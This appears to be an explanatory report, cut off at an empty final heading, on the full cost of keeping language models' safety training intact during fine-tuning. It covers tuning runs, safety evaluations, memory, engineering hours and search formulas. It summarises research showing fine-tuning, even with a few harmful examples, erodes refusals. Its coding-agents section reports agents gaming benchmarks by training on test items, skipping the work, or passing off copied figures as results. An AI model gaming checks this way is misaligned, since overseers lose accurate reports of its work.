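# The Full Cost of Preserving Alignment During Fine-Tuning: Tuning Compute, Evaluation, Storage and Engineering Effort

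## Why fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, and what an alignment tax is

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Before that, the model has usually learned to predict text from a very large general collection and then received safety training, also known as alignment, which teaches it to follow instructions and to decline requests for things like malware or bomb-making directions. A company that wants the aligned model to do one job well, such as answering customers' questions in English, Korean and Chinese, trains it again on examples of that job. By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers a way to do this or had announced one, according to the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Developers can also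 download a small open model and fine-tune it themselves, often on consumer hardware.

Fine-tuning can undo part of a model's safety training, even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers probably do not know this. Researchers have developed many safety retention methods, which are meant to keep a model's safety behaviour intact while it learns a new task. They often describe these methods as cheap, but whether that is right depends on what one counts as a cost.

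### How fine-tuning works

A training example for a chat model has a system prompt (standing instructions), a user's message and the reply the developer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, user message and wanted reply of example i. In words: adjust the weights until the wanted replies become as probable as possible. Nothing in the sum refers to harmful requests. If a change that improves support answers also makes refusals less likely, the training loss looks just as good.

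Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper and very common alternative. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose width is called the rank. The layer then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that training less than 1% of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the task, and a small adapted model can then replace a larger commercial one. Because W stays frozen, a developer can recover the original aligned model by removing the adapter, BA. The original serves as the reference model, which developers use as a baseline for comparison or try to keep the fine-tuned model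 close to.

### The discovery that harmless data does damage

Qi and colleagues trained two aligned models for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. When they trained on Dolly instead, a similar collection, the shares rose to 23.9% and 12.1%. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, taken from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only answers that scored 5 counted as harmful. The Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size, so careless settings cannot be the whole explanation, although larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the results worse.

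Most later papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers unsafely. The term is slightly misleading because the "attack" may be just a plainly worded harmful request.

Researchers still dispute why this happens. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the original answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B, the model they were about to train. Training the model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the original answers, so the novelty of the content or style seems to matter more than the act of updating the weights.

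Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, locate the damage late in the network. They took a Llama model that had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. At the position where its reply begins, they replaced the final layer's activations with those from the undamaged version. This restored 96.9% of the original margin by which refusal words outscored compliant ones. Ten safety examples were enough to return the model's ASR to zero. On this account, the model can still recognize a harmful request, and fine-tuning has disrupted only the final step that turns recognition into refusal. Another explanation is that particular training examples have gradients (the directions in which they push the weights) that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct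 still reached an ASR of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so conflict seems to explain some of the loss but not most of it. Other researchers attribute much of the loss to aggressive training settings, which would make a good part of it avoidable.

If the damage is this shallow, repairing it may take little compute, but the developer still has to detect it.

### How much the effect varies

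That is harder than the early results suggest, because the size of the loss, and sometimes its direction, changes from case to case. The type of fine-tuning makes a large difference. After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues measured an ASR of 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA, from a starting point of 6.2%. After 5,000 examples, the figures were 71.2% and 44.8%. The full fine-tuning result at 5,000 examples may be a poor guide to practice, because the model's score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, had fallen from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above guessing, and few developers would release such a model. The LoRA result is more worrying, because that model still scored 65.3% on MMLU and would look healthy on a standard test, yet it answered almost half of the harmful prompts.

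The effect also depends on the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings each. Harmfulness rose on average only for the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B. The two 8-billion-parameter models changed little, and Qwen-3-4B, which started out rather unsafe, improved. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found an even split, with seven of the medical versions committing fewer violations.

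Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model is, even when the starting model, data and settings are the same. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another.

A developer can also miss the loss by testing only in English. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%, but the team detected no change in English. Three native Korean readers confirmed the rise, though they found it to be roughly 40% to 75% of the size the classifier gave.

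Safety training can also largely survive later fine-tuning, as one study outside chat found. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents, models that act through software tools, where safety mostly means not doing damage while carrying out a legitimate request. Plaut trained four models for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain survived the second stage. That stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs and keeps the model close to a reference model, here the safety-trained version. This constraint, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks, may explain part of the persistence.

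### Harmless data and data with harmful examples

The results so far all concern harmless training data. Other studies cover training data that contains harmful examples, whether added by a malicious customer or left in by accident, and this data weakens safety training much more. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20 in fees.

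Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested both settings in *Unforgotten Safety*. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three tasks, and then repeated the fine-tuning with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, a share they took from earlier work. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning with no retention method.

| Task | Harmless data only | 10% harmful examples |
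|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

Fine-tuning on clean film reviews did little damage to the model's safety, but mixing in harmful examples left it with almost no defence against attacks. Protective methods also perform differently on clean and contaminated data. One method, which corrects each update that conflicts with stored safety examples, kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.9% on clean mathematics data, but the rate rose to 16.6% on the contaminated version.

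Many published cost figures come from experiments with harmful examples, so they describe what a company such as OpenAI might spend to protect a fine-tuning service against customers whose data it does not control. A small firm training on its own screened support logs faces the milder problem, and those figures may include protection it does not need.

### Three families of retention methods

Data-based methods change the training data. The most common method is to mix in harmful requests paired with refusals, and another is to select task examples that do less damage to safety. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that mixing helps, but *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that it does not reliably preserve safety across models.

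Regularization methods add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the fine-tuned model moves away from the reference model. The penalty may be based on changes in the weights or, as with a KL penalty, on changes in the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs.

Optimizer-based methods keep the same data and loss but change how training uses them to update the weights. A developer might lower the learning rate, use larger batches, or keep a running average of the weights during training (an exponential moving average, or EMA).

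### What counts as an alignment tax

An alignment tax, in the broad sense, is any extra cost of making or keeping an AI system aligned. Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, distinguishes three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready for use.

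This division also applies fairly well to fine-tuning. When Alssum and colleagues replayed stored safety examples during the mathematics training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 66.0% to 0.5%, and the share of problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. The 2.8-point drop in problems solved is a performance tax. Collecting the safety examples and choosing how heavily to weight them are part of the development tax, and the days this work takes are the delay.

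Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by how much more computing the aligned model needs, when answering, to match the baseline. If it matches the baseline only by writing two answers every time and keeping the better one ("best-of-2"), the computing per answer doubles and the tax is 100%. His second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, which he puts at 40%. Counting only the additional answers, as the first example does, would give three extra on 10% of tasks, or 30%. The slip does not affect the method, which converts a benchmark score into an amount of computing that a business can compare with its bills. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

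He offers no such conversion for the development tax, only a rough guess at its size for one model, and recent technical papers often leave it out of the definition altogether. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax by an equation:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

where Φ is the score on a set of general capability tests. Plaut uses the term in much the same way, for helpfulness lost to safety training. Both are looking at the reverse of the fine-tuning problem, since they ask what safety training does to ability and not what later training does to safety. The habit of measurement is the same in both directions, however: the tax is whatever the benchmark shows.

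Sun and colleagues' equation for the alignment tax leaves out training time, so a method that doubled the training time but preserved every benchmark point would have a tax of zero. Their own method, orthogonal gradient projection, adds training time. It removes the part of each safety update that would, to a first approximation, disturb general abilities. To find that part, it computes extra gradients on a small set of general examples and refreshes them every few steps. Plain safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, their method took 2 hours 56 minutes, and the older remedy of mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. Sun and colleagues report these times and say that such overhead belongs in the results.

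The times also cover only single runs with the settings already chosen. In the preference-training version of the method, refreshing the gradients every 2 steps gave a score of 80.6 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, while refreshing them every 10 steps gave 65.0. The more frequent refresh made the model somewhat worse at following instructions, so a developer has to train several versions, test each for safety and usefulness, and choose between them. Counting those runs, tests and working hours might show that the methods that seem to need few resources actually need more, and might change how the methods rank.

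## What belongs in the cost, including engineers' time

A developer weighing a safety retention method has two bills to compare: one for the project with the method, and one for the same project without it. The difference between them is

extra cost = D + K(mT + E) − K0·T + R + wH

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | Preparing safety data: writing, generating, buying or screening examples |
| K | Number of training runs with the method, counting every setting and every seed |
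| T | Cost of one plain fine-tuning run, including its usual task test |
| m | The method's slowdown (1 = as fast as a plain run, 2 = twice as long) |
| E | Cost of one safety evaluation |
| K0 | Number of runs the developer would have made anyway |
| R | Storage and extra memory |
| H | Engineering hours that the method adds |
| w | Price of an engineering hour |

D, T, E, R and w are measured in money, so GPU time is counted at its rental price. The formula leaves out lower task scores, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and a later release date. These drawbacks also matter, but they aren't billed, and a developer has to weigh them separately.

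The middle terms are easier to read after a little algebra:

K(mT + E) − K0·T = K0(m − 1)T + (K − K0)mT + KE

The full cost includes the slowdown on runs the developer would have made anyway, the entire cost of each additional run, a safety evaluation for every run, and engineers' time. Papers usually report only the single-run cost, (m − 1)T plus some memory, which leaves out additional runs, evaluation and engineering.

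Sun and colleagues' training times show how much the other terms can matter. Gradient projection added 67 minutes to a plain run of 109, and mixing in general data added 136, so projection is clearly faster for a single run. But projection has a refresh interval to set. If a developer tried four intervals and each run took about as long, the total would be about 595 minutes more than one plain run. Mixing would then be faster if its first run was good enough, though it might not be, since the share of general data also has to be set.

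K counts seeds as well as settings. Because safety varies from seed to seed, a single run can make a poor setting look good. Eight settings with three seeds each take 24 runs. Running each setting once, then repeating only the best two with two more seeds each, takes 12.

When T is very large, researchers may have to give up the extra seeds. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on data-centre H100s, which was too much for the team to repeat runs with other seeds. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, and without repeats it is hard to tell how much of that was chance.

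The formula subtracts no safety tests, so it assumes that the developer would otherwise have run none. A developer who would have tested the final model anyway should subtract one E from the total.

### Runs that serve the task as well as safety

The learning rate affects both how well a model learns its task and how much safety training it loses, so it is unclear whether a search over learning rates is a safety cost. Suppose a developer tries eight rates to get the best support answers, then picks the safest of the three that did well. All eight training runs would have happened anyway (K = K0 = 8 and m = 1), so the extra cost is three safety evaluations, or eight if the developer tests every model. For a developer who would otherwise have accepted the default rate and runs the same search purely for safety, the extra cost also includes seven more training runs, so the cost of a method depends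 partly on who is using it.

This way of counting gives the marginal cost, which is the cost added by the decision to protect safety. Splitting the cost of the search equally between the task and safety is reasonable for dividing a budget between two departments, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to adopt a method, because it assigns to safety part of the cost of runs that would happen anyway.

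Marginal cost depends on K0, which nobody can observe, so an inventor can make a method's marginal cost look low by assuming that users would have run a large search anyway. Reporting K and K0 separately lets readers substitute their own estimate of K0. Because K0·T is the same for every method under comparison, an error in K0 shifts all their marginal costs equally and doesn't change their ranking. It can still change the conclusion about whether any of them is worth using.

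The order of work matters too. Some developers settle the learning rate with plain runs before adding the safety method. They have already spent K0·T on those runs, so it can't be subtracted, and every run with the method is additional.

### Costs that a developer pays once

Some costs recur with every model, while others are incurred once and shared across models. If V is the recurring cost per model, F the one-time cost and N the number of models that share F, the total cost per model is V + F/N. Accountants call spreading F this way amortization.

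In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gives a rough idea of how one-time effort compares with recurring effort. OpenAI's first pass through its alignment pipeline, from collecting prompts to human evaluation, took about nine months for GPT-3. Later, with data and code to reuse, the company could produce a pretty good model in three. If three months are recurring and six are one-time, the average over four models is 4.5 months each. These figures are calendar months, but monetary costs can be averaged the same way.

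For fine-tuning, safety examples, test scripts and the code that connects a method to the training program should all carry over from one model to the next. It is less certain that tuned settings will. Some evidence comes from medical imaging. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 published methods for turning scanner measurements into images. The team tuned the methods on noise-free data and later retrained them on noisy data without a new search for settings. Several of the leading methods did very well with their old settings. One older method scored 0.61 after retraining, on a scale where 1 is nearly perfect, which was worse than the 0.70 it scored on the same noisy data without retraining. The team attributes this to the old settings. A developer who counts a search as a one-time cost assumes that this will not happen to the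 next model.

N is a forecast as well. A firm that fine-tunes one model and keeps it for two years has N = 1 and bears all of F. Even a large laboratory cannot assume that N will keep growing, because Leike expects today's alignment techniques to stop working on sufficiently capable models, and the developer would then have to build new techniques.

The search that a method's inventor ran does not belong in a later user's costs, because it is a sunk cost that the user's decision does not change. An estimate of what alignment costs society as a whole would include it once. Leike makes a similar division. He is willing to count the work of alignment researchers everywhere as a cost of developing a future artificial general intelligence, but he would leave the search for a permanent solution out of the budget for today's models, which do not depend on it.

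Users do pay for anything the inventor's search left unsettled. If the published settings work on a new model and dataset, K can stay close to K0. If they do not, each user has to search again, and a thousand users may together spend far more than the inventor did.

### When GPU-hours mislead

Most papers that report cost give it in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. This works well when every method fits on the same hardware and it doesn't matter how long a run takes.

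Memory is the most common exception. An 8-billion-parameter reference model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. On an 80 GB GPU with 50 GB in use, the extra copy fits, and holding it in memory adds no GPU-hours. On a 24 GB consumer card with 18 GB in use, it doesn't fit, so the developer has to rent a larger one. A developer who rents whole cards can price each GPU-hour at the rate for the card the method requires and put the difference in R. GB-hours (gigabytes held multiplied by hours) are more useful on a shared machine, where memory held by one job is unavailable to the others. They also suit weights stored on disk, since storage providers charge by size and time.

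Out-of-memory crashes can also make the number of runs a misleading measure of computing. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine search methods 24 hours each on one GPU to tune a small language model. A normal trial lasted five minutes, but a trial that ran out of memory crashed in under 30 seconds. Random search averaged 568 trials, 56% of which crashed this way. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a standard search method that learns from earlier trials, averaged only 317, with 11% crashing, and found better settings. Counting runs would overstate random search's computing nearly twofold relative to TPE's, because both used the same amount of GPU time.

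GPU-hours also don't measure how long a developer waits. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), AI agents spent 27 days running 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. They used 16 H100s, for a total of at most 10,368 GPU-hours. On one H100, the same work would have taken about 14 months, for roughly the same rent.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates cost from date because a system can be cheap to build and still arrive too late to compete. More GPUs save time only when runs can happen in parallel. Collecting data, training on it, testing the result and deciding what to change have to happen in order, so a developer with a deadline should estimate calendar time directly.

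### Engineers' time

The last term, wH, rarely appears in papers on safety retention. Engineers have to fit the method into an existing training program and check that it works with the model, the adapter and the data format. Debugging can take longer than usual because the task loss may look normal even when the safety penalty is broken. The method also needs maintenance whenever the base model or a software library changes. Finally, someone has to interpret the results, which takes more than reading a score. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham needed native speakers to find out that their automatic classifier had overstated the rise in harmful Korean answers.

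Very little of this work depends on the size of the model. A penalty term takes about as many lines of code for 1 billion parameters as for 70 billion. Leike says that alignment training in general is similar, and that improving a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar effort. He thinks spending rises somewhat with size in practice, because an expensive model justifies a larger team.

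T, on the other hand, falls steeply as models shrink, so engineering makes up a larger share of the cost for small models. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour in one study and $50 in the next. Even at the lower wage, one hour of work costs as much as 250 runs of Qi and colleagues' twenty-cent fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Real fine-tuning jobs are larger, but a small developer can easily lose money on a method that saves a few GPU-hours and takes two days to install.

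The only overall figure for a large laboratory is Leike's own, which he calls pretty rough. He guesses that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. That includes researchers' effort, building the training code, hiring and managing data labellers, and computing, so engineering time is only part of it. The figure is also for aligning a model originally rather than preserving that alignment during later fine-tuning, which should be a much smaller job.

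By the marginal standard, the figure probably also overstates the tax. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and human evaluators rated a 1.3-billion-parameter version above the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A company with no interest in safety would have paid for much of that work to get a better product.

Implementation effort may also determine whether anyone uses a method. Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and reduces general ability only slightly. They count both implementation effort and lost ability as parts of the "safety tax". This is their judgement, as they did not survey developers, but it is plausible. It also fits their own method, which adds documents to the training data and needs no new algorithm.

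Although the method is simple to install, much of the cost moved from H to D, because the team generated nearly 15 million synthetic documents, about 11 billion tokens (word fragments). They also found a cheaper way to experiment, by adding the documents only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, after 550 billion tokens of ordinary training. A developer can repeat that short stage many times for the price of one full run. With this approach, the finished model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

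### How far coding agents reduce the hours

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, have made some of this work take much less of engineers' time. In the medical imaging study, Maier and colleagues wrote no code by hand. Their agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, got 13 of the 26 methods working within two days. The team says each method usually takes days, weeks or sometimes months. The study's roughly 1,100 tuning runs used 134 GPU-hours in total. The researchers estimate that their hands-on work implementing and comparing the methods took on the order of hours, but they based this on an allowance of 7.5 minutes per code change, not a time log.

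The savings were uneven, and getting the scanner data into a physically correct form took many supervised rounds and more human effort than anything else in the project. Most safety retention methods seem closer to the 26 imaging methods than to that data problem, because they are short additions to a standard training program and have published descriptions. But the imaging agent had one fixed score to improve, while a developer preserving alignment has to track both safety and usefulness, and the safety score may come from an unreliable classifier.

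Agents can even rebuild a method without its inventor's code. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had agents rebuild the methods of four papers from the papers themselves, in twelve separate runs.

All twelve runs finished, and the agents matched all 158 results they had set out to reproduce, using a workflow that made them record evidence for every result and pass outside checks. With a plain prompt, agents often stopped partway or counted figures copied from the paper as their own results. Even with the checks, runs on the same paper differed in how long they took, how closely the numbers agreed and what the agent accepted as a match. A developer who has an agent reproduce a retention method still has to check whether it is the method in the paper.

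An agent may be the wrong tool for the search itself. When Ferreira and colleagues fixed the list of settings to tune, standard search software beat every agent that worked alone. An agent allowed to rewrite the training code came close, but the standard software found similarly good settings about four times faster. That comparison leaves out the cost of running the agent's language model. The best results came from a hybrid in which a language model adjusted some of the software's proposals. Someone tuning a penalty weight and a learning rate can therefore let an agent write the script and use free search software to choose the settings.

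The measured time savings from agents in ordinary programming are much smaller than in the imaging study, and less reliable. METR randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second study, begun that August, tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also found it hard to log their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running, and anyone trying to measure H will have the same problem.

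In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. METR has doubts about even those numbers, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. The tools are still improving quickly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compared two AI models, so it does not show how long the task would take without AI.

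The main objection to setting H near zero is that reviewing and judging the work still take time. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), which covers eleven algorithms from different fields, describes researchers moving from writing code to choosing problems and verifying experiments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when nobody does that part. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 each in model fees. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected both resulting papers. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

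Preserving alignment is a narrower task than open-ended research, so those failures may overstate the trouble. But deciding whether a safety test is large enough, or whether a fall in ASR is real, takes the same kind of judgement. Agents also sometimes cheat. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had ten hours on one H100 to improve a model's score on a given test. Some trained the model on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model and did no training. An agent told to lower the ASR could similarly train the model on the harmful test prompts, and the model would then look safe only on those prompts. Newer models' work still needs review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

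Agents' fees also belong in the cost, most simply as part of wH. In Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs, the fees came to less than $1,500 per run, which would buy 10 to 30 hours of a developer's time at METR's rates. Agents can also raise other costs. Once setting up a run takes almost no effort, developers are likely to make more runs, and each one adds mT + E. A larger search can therefore use up the money saved on a day of programming.

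## The cost of hyperparameter search

The number of training runs (K in the cost formula) depends mainly on how the developer searches for good settings and how many extra settings, such as a penalty weight or a correction interval, the retention method adds.

### Grid, random and staged search

In a grid search, the developer picks a few values for each setting and trains a model with every combination. With v values for each of s settings, this takes v^s runs. Trying four learning rates takes 4 runs, adding four penalty weights raises that to 16, and adding four correction intervals raises it to 64. Using three seeds for each combination brings the total to 192 runs, still with only four different learning rates.

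In a random search, the developer sets a range for each setting and draws every combination at random. The developer also fixes the number of runs in advance, so adding a setting doesn't multiply it, and each run tries a new value of every setting. If a share p of the combinations would give an acceptable model, n runs have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of finding at least one. When p is 40%, five runs succeed 92% of the time. Extra settings can still increase the number of runs needed, because their bad values lower p. If half the range of a new penalty weight ruins the model, p falls to 20% and the developer needs 11 runs for about the same chance.

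In a staged search, the developer tunes one setting, keeps the best value and moves on to the next. Three settings with four values each take only 10 runs, four for the first setting and three new ones for each of the others. This assumes that the best value of one setting doesn't depend on the others, which is often false. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics with LoRA. With 16 examples per batch, the best learning rate was 0.0002, and the model scored 20.0%. At the same rate, it scored only 15.9% with 128 examples per batch, so a staged search would have rejected the larger batch. With a rate of 0.0011, however, the model scored 20.3% with the larger batch.

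Their results also suggest a good order for the stages. Once they had tuned the learning rate, the best scores at batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128 were within half a point of each other. They advise people with little compute to fix a small or medium batch size and use their runs to tune the learning rate. A penalty weight probably interacts with the learning rate too, since both affect how far the model's weights move, so the neighbouring learning rates are worth retrying after choosing the penalty weight.

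### The expected best result after n runs

Papers usually report the score of the best run and often leave out how many runs it took to find it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best score that a random search of n runs can be expected to find, for every n up to the number of runs made. If a researcher has made B runs and sorted their scores from v₁ (lowest) to v_B (highest), the estimate is

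expected best of n = Σ vᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n draws from the B runs all score vᵢ or lower, so the bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the best score drawn. The researcher already has all the scores, so the calculation needs no more training.

Suppose four runs of method A score 71, 72, 73 and 74 on a task, and four runs of method B score 60, 70, 72 and 80. The last column of the table uses a corrected formula, explained below.

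| Runs tried (n) | Method A | Method B | Method B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 75.7 |
| 3 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| 4 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 80.0 |

A is the better choice for a developer who has compute for only one run, and B is better for one who has compute for two. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real experiments. On a sentiment test, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, was better for fewer than about 10 runs, and a neural network was better for larger searches. In another comparison, the best of three ways to represent words changed as the compute budget grew from under two hours to about ten days.

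*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee et al., 2020) proved that the estimate is too low on average whenever n is above 1 and the scores vary. The formula draws runs with replacement, so it can waste a draw by picking the same run twice. In the example, two draws with replacement miss method B's best run with probability (3/4)², or 56%, while two different runs chosen from the four miss it half the time.

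The general proof compares the chance that all n draws come from the k lowest scores. With replacement, this chance is (k/B)ⁿ. Without replacement, it is k/B × (k−1)/(B−1) × …, and every factor after the first is smaller than k/B. The original formula therefore gives too much weight to low scores. Averaging the best score over every set of n different runs removes the bias, because each set is itself a fair example of an n-run random search:

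corrected expected best of n = Σ vⱼ · C(j−1, n−1) / C(B, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the table, the correction adds 2.7 points to method B at n = 4. It would add only 0.4 to method A, whose scores are close together, so the bias hurts methods more when they are sensitive to their settings. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 runs, the original formula on average ranked two neural networks in the wrong order once n reached 20. Estimates from a small sample remain imprecise even with the correction, and neither formula predicts what a search of more than B runs would find.

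### Comparing methods at the same tuning budget

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should judge optimizers by how well they can be expected to perform within a given tuning budget. One optimizer might give the best result but do poorly outside a very narrow range of learning rates, while another gives slightly worse results over a wide range. Comparing only their best results favours the first, although most people with only a few tuning runs would do better with the second.

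One study of optimizers counts the range of settings to search as part of the optimizer, so the optimizer's designer has to state the range in advance. The study tests each optimizer by training many models with settings drawn from its range, then simulating searches of different sizes by sampling from the results. Across nine tasks, the most reliable choice was Adam, a widely used optimizer, with its learning rate tuned and its other settings left at their defaults. This held even at large search budgets, although tuning more settings became more useful as the budget grew.

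The same test would suit safety retention methods. A method's developers would publish a range for each new hyperparameter, and other researchers would measure the best result they get from searching those ranges with 5, 10 or 20 runs. A method with one hyperparameter that works well across a wide range of values could then beat a method with three that need precise tuning, even if the second method reported better results in its own paper.

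Sivaprasad and colleagues measure the search budget in runs, but retention methods differ too much in speed for run counts to give a fair comparison. Eight runs of Sun and colleagues' gradient projection take as long as about 13 runs of plain fine-tuning, so plain fine-tuning should get 13 runs in the comparison. If safety tests take a long time, the budget should include them too.

### Choosing for safety and usefulness together

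These tools optimize a single score, but a developer preserving alignment needs a model that is both safe and good at its task. The developer could combine safety and task performance in a weighted sum, but would have to decide how many points of ASR one point of accuracy is worth, and an unsafe model could still get a good combined score if its accuracy were high enough.

It is simpler to set a ceiling on ASR and take the best task score among the runs below it. A run above the ceiling can count as having the original aligned model's task score, because the developer can always release that model instead. The corrected formula then works as before.

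Suppose the ASR ceiling is 5% and the original model scores 55. Ordered from lowest to highest task score, method A's four runs have ASRs of 2%, 3%, 4% and 6%, and method B's have ASRs of 1%, 3%, 2% and 12%. Each method's highest-scoring run exceeds the ceiling and is excluded.

| Expected best of two runs (corrected) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Task score with ASR of 5% or less | 72.3 | 69.3 |

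Method B looked better with two runs, but its advantage depended on a run whose model nobody should release. The result depends on the ASR ceiling, so papers should report it for a few ceilings. Developers may also want to limit over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything passes any ASR test.

Each added requirement lengthens the search. If 40% of settings give good task scores and a quarter of those also keep the attack success rate (ASR) low enough, only 10% are acceptable. A developer then needs 22 random runs for a 90% chance of finding an acceptable setting, compared with five if only task scores mattered. The overlap could easily be smaller, because larger learning rates can help a model learn its task but generally made the loss of safety worse in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

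A longer search also makes it more likely that some runs will score under the ceiling by chance, and among 22 runs a few may do so. The developer therefore has to test the chosen model again on prompts that were not used to choose it.

### How much computing goes into development

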